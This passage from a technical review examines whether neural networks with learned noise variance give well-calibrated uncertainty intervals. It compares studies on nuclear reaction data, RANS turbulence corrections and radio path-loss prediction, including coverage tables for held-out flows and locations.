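where ENDF/B-VIII.1 is a second library, which experts compile from measurements and calculations.

Each library gives a curve for every nucleus, so the targets at two neighbouring energies are not independent readings and do not have ordinary measurement noise. The network has a second output for the noise variance, trained with the loss described in the previous section. This output estimates the disagreement among the libraries that the network's five inputs cannot explain. Saha and De call this intrinsic variability in the evaluated data, but adding more inputs could reduce it.

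The paper divides 8,110 data points at random into training, validation and test sets, and describes the test set as a check on nuclei beyond the training domain. But a random split will usually put parts of the same nucleus's curve in both the training and test sets, which makes the test easier.

A harder test of the mean uses a separate group of six heavy nuclei that were left out entirely. The correction reduced the error for five of them. For bismuth-209, the typical error on the logarithmic scale fell from 2.20 to 0.30, or from a factor of nine to a factor of 1.35. For the sixth, polonium-210, it rose from 0.18 to 0.37.

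Saha and De plot uncertainty bands but do not report what share of the held-out values the bands contain. Their plot comparing predictions with laboratory measurements for two zinc isotopes shows only the mean predictions. Their results therefore provide more support for the corrected means than for the error bars.

Another nuclear study, *Learning Nuclear Structure with AI* (2026), checked such intervals for nuclear radii by using one part of the data to set their width and a different part to test them. Overall coverage was close to the stated level for randomly held-out nuclei. The study also measured coverage separately in small regions of the nuclear chart, to find errors that cancel in the overall figure. Intervals for unmeasured nuclei remain untested and rely on errors for measured nuclei with similar features.

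### Learned noise in turbulence models

Engineers often compute turbulent flows with fast approximate equations, which can fail where the flow separates from a surface. Buchanan, Eidi and Dwight (2026), in *Bayesian neural network correction of RANS turbulence models with uncertainty quantification*, trained networks to predict corrections to these equations. As training targets, they used the corrections that would make the equations reproduce one detailed simulation of flow over a hill.

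This calculation is deterministic, but the network still needs a noise term because two places in the flow can have the same five input values and require different corrections, and because the simulation's averages contain some statistical error. Buchanan and colleagues made the noise standard deviation proportional to the local rate at which turbulence loses energy, with a factor that the network learns for each input. A prior on the standard deviation penalizes values that are close to zero or too large.

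On 476 held-out cells of the simulated flow, intervals of one and two standard deviations contained 71% and 95% of the correction values for turbulent energy, close to the intended 68% and 95%. Buchanan and colleagues then applied the same network, without retraining, to five other flows. R² is the share of variation in the true corrections that the predicted mean explains, and is negative if a constant would predict them better.

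| Flow | Steepest slope | R² of the mean | Within one s.d. |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hill, all cells | 40.6° | 0.94 | 75% |
| Widened hill | 29.8° | 0.67 | 68% |
| Curved step | 34.0° | −0.15 | 46% |
| Standard hill, slower flow | 40.7° | 0.63 | 36% |
| NASA hump | 40.4° | 0.66 | 23% |
| Narrowed hill | 59.8° | 0.00 | 10% |

The intervals could be poor even when the shape was familiar or the mean was accurate. The standard hill is almost as steep as the training hill, but the intervals' coverage there was only half the intended level. The predicted mean was far more accurate for the NASA hump than for the curved step, yet the intervals were worse. About 30% of the hump's cells had inputs more than three standard deviations from the training distribution, so checking the inputs could have given some warning.

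Adding the curved step to the training data raised coverage for that flow from 46% to 82%. Coverage changed much less for the other four flows, and for the widened hill it fell from 68% to 61%.

Engineers need the uncertainty in the flow rather than in the corrections, and this depends partly on the noise's correlation length, which the researchers had to choose. The noise variance in each cell was the same in all their tests. When they added independent noise to each cell, the flow solver smoothed it out, and the spread of the predicted turbulent energy did not increase. Noise correlated over the distance they had measured in the training errors increased the spread by 4%. They adopted twice that distance, which increased it by 17%. A still longer distance increased it by 54%.

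In a later study from the same group, *Bayesian Kolmogorov–Arnold networks for trustworthy Reynolds-stress closures*, Eidi, Jigjid and colleagues (2026) used a different type of network and also learned the noise variance. They again found good calibration on familiar flows and overconfidence on new geometries, where the estimated uncertainty about the function increased, but by less than the errors did.

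### Comparing the cases

Learned noise can also give accurate intervals in new places. *Heteroscedastic Neural Networks for Path Loss Prediction with Link-Specific Uncertainty* used radio signal measurements from drives around six British towns and cities, testing on each place a network trained on the other five. The 95% intervals contained 95.1% of the measurements from the places left out of training.

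The 95% intervals of an otherwise similar model with constant noise had 93.2% coverage. The model's noise standard deviation, estimated from validation errors, was 6.9 decibels, but its typical error in new places was 7.4 decibels. If the errors were Gaussian, this difference alone would reduce the coverage of a 95% interval to about 93.2%. Intervals from an industry-standard formula, which assumes a standard deviation of 4 or 6 decibels depending on whether anything blocks the signal, covered only 69% of the measurements in London.

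| Case | Source of the noise level | Intervals tested on new data? | Did test inputs resemble training inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building electricity | learned from autumn errors | no | partly; a new season, and the building's use had changed |
| Supernova distances | published errors plus a learned variance | yes, after rescaling | yes, but the bursts extend much farther |
| Nuclear reactions | learned | no | yes for the random split, less so for left-out nuclei |
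| Turbulence corrections | learned | yes | yes in the same flow, often not in the other five |
| Radio signals | learned | yes | largely; new places but the same kind of measurement |

Only the supernova study used an independent estimate of the measurement errors, and its first intervals were still too wide. The radio and turbulence studies both learned the noise, but their results in new settings were very different. The radio network had real measurement noise and five training locations, while the turbulence network had deterministic targets and a single training flow. We cannot tell from these two studies which difference was responsible.

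A handful of cases also cannot show how often such intervals fail. The researchers chose their own data, test sets and scores, and studies with disappointing intervals may be less likely to be published. A large number of test points can also make the evidence look stronger than it is. Errors in neighbouring cells of a flow are correlated, so the turbulence study provides five tests of transfer to a new flow, however many cells those flows contain.
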